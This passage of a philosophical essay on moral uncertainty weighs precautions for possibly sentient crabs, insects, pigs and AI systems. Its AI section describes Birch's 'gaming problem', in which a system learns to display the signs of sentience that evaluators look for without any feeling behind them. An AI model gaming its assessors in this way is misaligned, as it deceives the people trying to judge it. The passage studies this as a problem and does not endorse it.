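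Adenitire, in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026), objects to how Birch reaches his principles. Birch looks for a duty that all reasonable moral and religious views can support, and arrives at a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering. Adenitire fears this sets the standard of protection as low as the least demanding view, especially since Birch includes views on which animals have no moral status. Birch concedes in the book that his principles are thin, but says stronger ones would lose the agreement he needs. He presents his principles as a minimum that people may go beyond. A realist will still worry that this minimum is less than animals are owed. David DeGrazia's commentary, *From the edge to the grounds of "sentientism"* (2026), discusses the foundations of sentientism, which Birch's search for agreement lets him leave open.

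Birch holds that sentient insects have no right against harm that is necessary for health or farming. Pepper (2026) challenges this view in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*. Birch (2026) replies in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* that giving robust rights to individual insects is untenable, and that we should therefore look harder for other ways of taking insects seriously.

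### Over-attribution and machines

Mistakenly protecting AI systems could do far more harm than mistakenly protecting crabs. Stunning crabs adds a small expense for one trade, but companies and governments use AI for many purposes, so rules about how to treat it could slow medical research or make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Some people conclude that wrongly protecting AI systems could be as bad as wrongly ignoring them.

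Let *p* be the credence that a system is sentient, *H* the loss if we ignore a sentient system, and *C* the loss if we protect one that feels nothing. Protection has the lower expected loss when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *H* is nine times *C*, protection is better for any *p* above 0.1. If *H* and *C* are equal, it is better only when *p* is above 0.5, so there is no reason for precaution and we should act on whichever possibility is more likely.

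In *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* (2023), Danaher argues that over-attribution may be the greater risk for artificial beings. He accepts the usual cautionary argument that we should avoid an option that would be seriously wrong if our doubts proved justified, provided the alternative requires little sacrifice. But he insists on checking how much sacrifice it requires for each kind of being. He also notes that people tend to see minds where there are none, and that companies often design machines to encourage this.

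Danaher is right to consider the downsides of protection, but *C* depends on the measure as well as on the being. If a chatbot feels nothing, letting it leave an abusive conversation does almost no harm, but a law against ever shutting it down could be disastrous. The risks of wrongly granting and wrongly withholding protection may therefore be roughly equal for full legal rights and very unequal for small courtesies, and nobody has to settle which error is worse for AI in general. Small courtesies could still do less obvious harm if they persuade users that a chatbot loves them.

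The evidence is also easier to fake. Birch calls this the gaming problem: a system trained on human writing, or its designer, may learn which signs people look for and produce them without any feeling behind them. He would discount any marker we have reason to think a system has gamed. He would look instead for deeper signs, such as something like a global workspace that a system has learned to build without anyone deliberately putting it there. Since AI changes quickly, he thinks regulation should go beyond what current systems require. He would also require licenses for companies whose work creates even a small risk of making a sentience candidate. Lori Marino rejects the starting point in a 2026 commentary, stating in its title that AI "is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient".

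We have to decide how to treat animals that already exist, but we could avoid this problem with AI by not building systems that may or may not be able to suffer. Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose the less restrictive rule that we build only systems that are clearly conscious or clearly not, so that people know which ones to protect.

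McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that we can't agree on which cases are clear. Some experts are confident that current language models aren't conscious, while others think it an open question. Chandaria and colleagues got widely varying credences for the same systems, which supports this objection. McClelland makes a similar complaint about precautionary rules. If an estimate of how likely a system is to be sentient has a huge margin of error, we often can't tell whether the system meets the rule's threshold.

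McClelland suggests asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious. Sharks, for example, lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can be sure they don't experience colour even if we don't know whether they experience anything. Similarly, an AI system with no such states can't suffer even if it is conscious. McClelland thinks ordinary research can make progress on identifying these states, whereas science may never be able to settle questions about consciousness. He would allow companies to build systems without these states and tell them not to build systems with them.

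The question is useful because a clear "no" would easily free a system from suspicion, at least if sentientism is true. A "yes" is harder to act on. McClelland rejects a precautionary version of his own idea partly because, on some theories of valence, a great many machines would qualify. But if those theories are right, his ban would cover the same machines, and he puts the burden on critics to show that progress in AI requires them. Researchers also disagree about whether a system without a body can have the right kind of states, and more experiments may not settle that.

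Some of the systems McClelland would forbid may already be in use. He cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues that found "functional emotions" in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a study by Keeling and colleagues in which language models made trade-offs involving states described to them as painful or pleasant. He doesn't think such studies show that the models have valenced states, since a model may only be imitating its training data or playing a role. If these studies do show that, a rule about what to build comes too late for those models, and their makers need a rule about how to treat them.

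Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some rules of this kind. Mikeda cites its research programme on AI welfare as an example of what should be done even on weak evidence. In August 2025 the company let two of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users, while saying it was very unsure whether the models had any moral status. That November it committed to keeping the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. Its January 2026 document on the character it wants Claude to have again described Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain.

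These measures require little effort, so they would be easy to justify even at a low credence that the models can suffer. It is less clear whether they would help. Ending an abusive conversation helps a model only if the conversation was bad for it, and the user can immediately start another. A model's interview answers are also the kind of evidence that Birch would discount.

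## Recklessness, rights, character and the duty to find out

A cook who thinks a crab may well be in agony when boiled alive, and boils it anyway to save a few seconds, seems to have done something bad even if crabs feel nothing and nobody was hurt. Some philosophers defend caution by starting from this reaction rather than from the harm a precaution would prevent on average.

### Douglas and the pig

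In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) imagines a man, Douglas, who is deciding whether to kill a pig for dinner. Douglas likes pork, but he has other food he would enjoy and knows is permissible. He would spare the pig if he knew it had significant moral status, which here means enough to make killing it for food wrong. He thinks hard about whether it does, can't decide, and kills it.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen hold that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for their ignorance. Guerrero offers Douglas as a counterexample. Douglas isn't to blame for his ignorance, because he made a reasonable effort to answer a hard question. But Guerrero thinks he is to blame for killing the pig, because he knew he didn't have the answer and could easily have eaten something else.

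Guerrero's principle, "Don't Know, Don't Kill", has four parts.

| Part | What it takes to be at fault | Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowing that one doesn't know the answer | He has tried to decide and can't |
| Question | Whether a living organism has significant moral status | Whether it is wrong to kill a pig for food |
| Act | Killing the organism or having it killed | He kills the pig |
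| Justification | Not believing that anything of substantial moral significance compels one to kill | He only likes the taste |

By this principle, Douglas is to blame even if pigs turn out not to matter. Guerrero distinguishes actual risk from apparent risk. Driving recklessly down a busy street poses an actual risk to others. Someone who demolishes a building without checking inside may endanger nobody, because the building may be empty, but for all they know they are about to kill someone. Guerrero thinks they are to blame whether or not anyone is inside.

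This comparison works better for the cook, who is unsure about a fact, than for Douglas, who may know all about pigs and be unsure only about morality. Harman, who thinks moral doubt rarely calls for caution, could blame Douglas if pigs matter morally, but it is hard to see what she could blame him for if they don't.

Guerrero considers a numerical reading of the justification. Suppose Douglas thinks there is a 50% chance that pigs have significant moral status, and that killing a pig with that status is a wrong of 100 points. The expected wrong is 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, so Douglas would need more than 50 points in favour of killing the pig. Guerrero prefers a looser reading, on which people must believe that they have decisive moral reason to kill, all things considered, partly because people hardly ever have such figures.

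Abortion is another case. If a woman thinks there is an even chance that a fetus matters as much as a person, then on the numerical reading little except a danger to her health would justify an abortion. Guerrero thinks she could also reasonably be moved by the effect on her life plans, the difficulty of raising a child, or a right to decide what happens in her own body. His principle therefore condemns abortion only in the unusual case where a woman is unsure of the fetus's status and doesn't herself believe that anything serious compels her. The looser reading makes the principle easier to accept, but it gives less help to people who can't tell whether their reason is serious enough.

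### Crabs, insects and trees

The cook's spike kills the crab, as the pot does, so if the cook is unsure whether it is wrong to kill crabs for food, "Don't Know, Don't Kill" counts against serving crab at all. The cook needs a companion principle, which Guerrero calls "Don't Know, Don't Injure", to justify preferring the spike to the pot. Under this principle, people who know that they don't know whether a being can feel pain are to blame for doing what would hurt it if it could, unless they believe that something of moral significance compels them. A cook who is sure that a painless death doesn't wrong a crab could break this principle by using the pot without breaking "Don't Know, Don't Kill".

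Both principles allow people to kill insects for a serious purpose, such as preventing malaria or protecting food that people need. Swatting a moth because it is annoying doesn't serve such a purpose, so Guerrero's principle implies that someone who does this while unsure whether moths matter is to blame, which many people will find hard to believe.

The difficulty is worse with trees. A woman who is 95% sure that trees don't matter still knows that she doesn't know whether they do, so she seems blameworthy whenever she uses paper without a serious reason. Guerrero considers limiting the principle to people whose confidence is below about 80%, which would excuse her. But a fixed threshold suits demanding precautions better than easy ones, because it would also excuse a cook who is 90% sure that crabs don't matter, even though the spike takes only a few seconds.

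Guerrero also suggests accepting the result about trees. If the woman really worries about trees and could carry her shopping in plastic instead, she is ignoring what she takes to be a moral reason. He thinks it reasonable to be unsure about pigs, octopuses and turkeys, but not about carrots or rocks.

### Rights and the chance of violating them

Many people think killing violates rights and is not merely a harm to add to other harms. Seth Lazar's *In dubious battle* (2018) compares two ways of applying such a view when the facts are uncertain. We could set a threshold, like the criminal court's "beyond a reasonable doubt", and allow killing only when we are that sure it is permissible. Or we could weigh each reason for and against killing by its probability. Lazar thinks thresholds face insurmountable obstacles and weighing is more promising.

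One problem with a threshold is that a danger can be divided into smaller dangers that each fall below it, a problem that thresholds for nematodes also face. Another is that small risks to different victims can add up to a large risk that somebody is wronged. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that rights belong to individuals, so we should apply the threshold to each possible victim separately.

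Suppose a trawler's net kills fifty species, each with an independent 5% chance of being sentient, and the threshold for moral consideration is 10%. If the crew considers each species separately, it may ignore them all. But the chance that at least one species is sentient is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the sentience of many species may depend on the same theory of consciousness. Still, a rule meant to respect individuals looks inadequate if people can follow it while very probably hurting some of them.

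Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, shows that weighing doesn't commit us to always doing the most good. He describes a rule that lets people choose an option with less than the highest expected moral value if every better option would demand an unreasonable sacrifice from them or is better only because it benefits them. Using the spike demands almost no sacrifice from the cook, so the rule requires it if it is the better option, but the rule probably doesn't require anyone to spend a career rescuing crabs.

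*Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility* (Lazar 2019) distinguishes discounting verdicts about what is permissible by their probability from discounting the reasons behind those verdicts. Suppose two ways of killing a crab would both be permissible even if crabs feel pain, but one is gentler. A cook who considers only the verdicts would rank the two methods equally and miss the reason to prefer the gentler one.

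Lazar also thinks that taking a greater risk makes a killing worse in itself. In *Risky Killing* (2017), Allie demolishes a building for profit and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version she thought there was a 1% chance that someone was there, and in another she had heard a voice and thought the chance was 80%. By going ahead at 80%, she treats the profit as worth at least 0.8 of an innocent life, compared with at least 0.01 of a life when she goes ahead at 1%. Lazar concludes that she shows Bruce more disrespect in the second version, and that this makes killing him a more serious wrong, not just a more blameworthy one.

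By the same sum, a cook who has a credence of 0.3 that crabs feel pain and boils one alive to save ten seconds treats the crab's agony as no worse than losing about 33 seconds. But Lazar's argument concerns actual victims. If crabs feel nothing, there may be nobody for the cook to disrespect, and Guerrero's notion of apparent risk better describes the fault.

It is also unclear whether crabs could have rights of this kind. Lazar gives moral status to beings with sufficiently advanced rational and moral capacities, which a crab almost certainly lacks, though he says that people who eat meat risk wronging animals that may have moral status. The cook's reason for using the spike could simply be that suffering is bad for whoever feels it, whether or not the crab has rights.

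Lazar adds that moral realists face a question about how cautious to be. If there are truths about how to treat others under risk, there may be a correct degree of caution, even though many people think one person can rationally accept a gamble that another would refuse. One proposal is to adopt the attitude to risk of those who bear it, but this doesn't help with crabs, since nobody knows whether crabs have an attitude to risk. Lazar suggests being more cautious when the worst outcome is really bad.

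### What a decent person notices

Simon Knutsson and Christian Munthe argue in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* that when we are unsure whether an animal is sentient, we often can't work out exactly what to do. We don't know whether insects feel anything, or how much, and we can't easily predict how our acts affect them. Sparing the insects on a crop, for example, could lead to a larger population and more suffering later. Precautions also take time and money that could have helped animals that clearly suffer, and if insects feel nothing, we will have wasted both.

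They do accept specific duties when a precaution is easy to take. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood made his students anaesthetise insects before experiments that might hurt them, which took a few extra minutes. Someone buying a tie should probably choose a synthetic one over silk. In such cases, most of the decision has already been made, so few alternatives remain to compare. The same is true of the cook, who has to choose between two ways of killing a crab.

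In harder cases, Knutsson and Munthe turn from acts to character. They argue that a decent person is disposed to notice and consider the possible interests of any being that science gives us good reason to think may suffer. These beings include fish and some invertebrates, which we often affect. So a decent person walking in a forest would bear in mind that she may be treading on animals that feel. Bearing this in mind doesn't settle whether she should stay at home.

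That claim is easy to accept because it requires so little. A cook could think seriously about every crab and still boil it. Knutsson and Munthe expect that people who start noticing such animals will also start treating them differently, which is plausible, but they offer no study showing it. They also cite a reading of Aristotle on which caution is a virtue between rashness and excessive caution. We can't find that middle without some idea of how much the animals' possible suffering matters.

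Knutsson and Munthe's view does help with cooks who have never wondered whether crabs matter. Such a cook doesn't know that he doesn't know, so Guerrero's principle doesn't apply to him. If that principle were the only ground for blame, people could avoid blame by never thinking about animals. Knutsson and Munthe can say that the cook's failure to notice is itself a defect.

### When ignorance is no excuse

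Guerrero's stronger answer is that the cook may be to blame for his ignorance. Guerrero describes a dogsitter who has read Descartes and believes dogs are machines and can't feel pain. The dogsitter has magazines on his coffee table with detailed explanations of why this is false, and he could phone a friend who has taken a class in animal psychology. He has considered checking but hasn't bothered. He regularly pushes a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail because the other route is slightly longer. The dog seems to be in great pain, but he tells himself it isn't.

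The dogsitter should obviously have found out more. Guerrero explains how much more by comparing two people who want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he can knock, shout and leave. Jill is about to demolish the house, so she has to search every room, perhaps twice. After shouting through the door, Jill may have the same evidence as Jack, but she can't act on it yet. Guerrero concludes that the more serious it would be to act on a belief that turned out false, the more a person must do to check it first.

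The duty to find out has limits. Guerrero imagines a man called Clint whose kitchen light has two switches, one of which, by some obscure mechanism, gives two strangers heart attacks. Clint isn't to blame for not investigating the switches, because nothing suggests they might be dangerous. A cook today is closer to Jill than to Clint, because a crab struggling in hot water is an obvious reason to ask whether the crab feels pain, and the cook can find a summary of the evidence in a few minutes. Someone who kills nematodes while digging a garden is more like Clint.

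Zimmerman and Rosen would ask how the cook came to be ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out their argument. We can't choose what to believe, so if people are to blame for their ignorance, it must be because of something they did earlier, such as throwing away a safety manual unread. But they are to blame for that only if they knew it was wrong, or are to blame for not knowing. The same question arises about that further ignorance, so the blame must eventually trace back to an act that someone did knowing it was wrong. Many people who never think about crabs probably didn't become ignorant through such an act.

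Guerrero replies that the more serious an act is, the more inquiry it demands, even if the person doesn't realise how serious it is. Rosen thinks that an ancient Hittite lord would have needed to be a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong, and so isn't to blame for owning slaves. Guerrero doubts that it was so hard to see, given how brutally owners had to treat people. This seems right about slavery, where the victims could speak for themselves. It is less clear for a cook a century ago, who had little to read about crabs and couldn't be told by the crabs themselves.

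The duty to inquire may also be circular. Lazar is inclined to think that people should act on the probabilities they would have after doing the morally appropriate amount of research. But how much research is appropriate seems to depend on how likely it is that something important is at stake, which is one of the things the research is supposed to establish.

### What an answer would be worth

Decision theory offers a partial way out, because we can use our present credence to estimate how much better we would choose if we knew more. In the minister's table, with a credence of 0.3 that crabs are sentient, requiring stunning was the best policy, with an expected value of 4.1. Suppose the minister could learn the truth before deciding. If crabs are sentient, the minister would stop the trade, which is worth 0. If they aren't, the minister would leave kitchens alone, which is worth 10. The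 expected value of deciding with full knowledge is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so certainty is worth 7 − 4.1 = 2.9 units. The minister shouldn't give up more than that for any research on crab sentience.

Real experiments don't provide certainty. The next table supposes a test that is equally reliable whether or not crabs are sentient.

| What the minister can learn | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
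| Nothing | 4.1 | 0 |
| Result of a test that is right 70% of the time | 4.1 | 0 |
| Result of a test that is right 80% of the time | 4.18 | 0.08 |
| Result of a test that is right 95% of the time | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| The truth | 7 | 2.9 |

The test that is right 70% of the time is no use to the minister. A positive result would raise the credence to 0.5 and a negative one would lower it to about 0.16, but stunning is the best policy either way. With the 80% test, a positive result would raise the credence to about 0.63, just enough to justify stopping the trade. Scientists may value a study for changing what people believe, but it helps the minister only if it could change the policy.

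A better stunner could be worth more than knowing whether crabs are sentient. If stunning crabs benefits people equally whether or not the crabs are sentient, its value of −5 if they are sentient is a benefit of 8 minus 13 for the remaining suffering. A stunner that removed all the suffering would be worth 8 either way, at least if a painless death isn't bad for a crab. The expected gain would be 3.9, compared with 2.9 for certainty about sentience.

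All these figures depend on the invented values in the minister's table, and research can itself do harm. Elwood and Appel studied hermit crabs by giving them electric shocks, which was bad for the crabs if crabs feel pain. Lazar's circle also remains a partial problem for the calculation, because a minister who chooses a starting credence carelessly will get an unreliable estimate of what research is worth.

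### Mistakes that nobody has noticed

Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably doing something terrible without realising it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He writes for fellow moral realists and assumes that sincere people can be guilty of great wrongs.

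One of his arguments is that, given history, ours is very unlikely to be the first generation to get everything right. Almost every earlier society did things that we now find appalling, and many of the people involved thought they were behaving well. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

His other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of fifteen practices, such as our prisons or our response to world poverty, isn't a catastrophe. If the fifteen are independent, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. They may not be independent, since a single error in our moral thinking could lie behind several practices, and the chance that all fifteen are fine would then be higher. But Williams thinks that a full list would be much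 longer and that many items deserve less than 95% confidence.

One of his examples is about animals. Suppose a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. Slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year in the United States would then be as bad as killing a million people a year.

We can guard against some possible catastrophes one at a time, for example by giving up meat, but we can't guard against all of them. Precautions compete for money, guarding against one mistake can increase the risk of the opposite mistake, and nobody can take precautions against a mistake that nobody has thought of. Williams therefore wants society to become better at discovering and correcting its mistakes. The discoveries have to reach the right people. If a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a biologist knows that dolphins are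 conscious and an engineer knows how to make a safer net, dolphins won't benefit until somebody puts these facts together and persuades the fishermen or the legislature.

To correct its mistakes, a society needs savings and laws it can easily change. In 1861 the United States Congress passed an amendment that would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery, but the states never ratified it. Williams prefers laws that expire unless legislators renew them. This approach would suit insect farming. A government could issue licences for a few years at a time, and so avoid creating an industry too large to close if someone later shows that insects suffer.

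Williams also thinks that faster moral progress could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, perhaps including a lower standard of living and less privacy. This is much harder to accept, because such sacrifices would certainly hurt people now, while the benefit depends on whether research finds the catastrophe and whether anyone acts on it. He admits that the measures could themselves be mistakes.

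### If nobody can ever know

Williams's case for more research assumes that research can succeed, but perhaps no experiment will ever show whether crabs are conscious. Nobody can have a duty to discover what can't be discovered, but that wouldn't excuse the cook from being careful. Douglas had already made every reasonable effort to find out about pigs, and Guerrero still blames him for what he did next. If crab sentience is unknowable, the cook is permanently in a similar position and can't defend putting crabs in the pot by saying that the science isn't finished.

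Researchers could still learn useful things. They can measure whether stunning stops activity in a crab's nerves without knowing what that activity made it feel. McClelland's question about which states would feel bad if a being were conscious may also be easier to answer than whether it is conscious. Assuming that a question is unanswerable is also risky. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within about thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight.

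Birch says there may be no fact about whether some animals are conscious. If there is no such fact about crabs, no instrument can settle the question, and the cook will still have to decide how much a crab's possible interests matter. More moral philosophy might help with that decision, though Douglas thought about it and made no progress.
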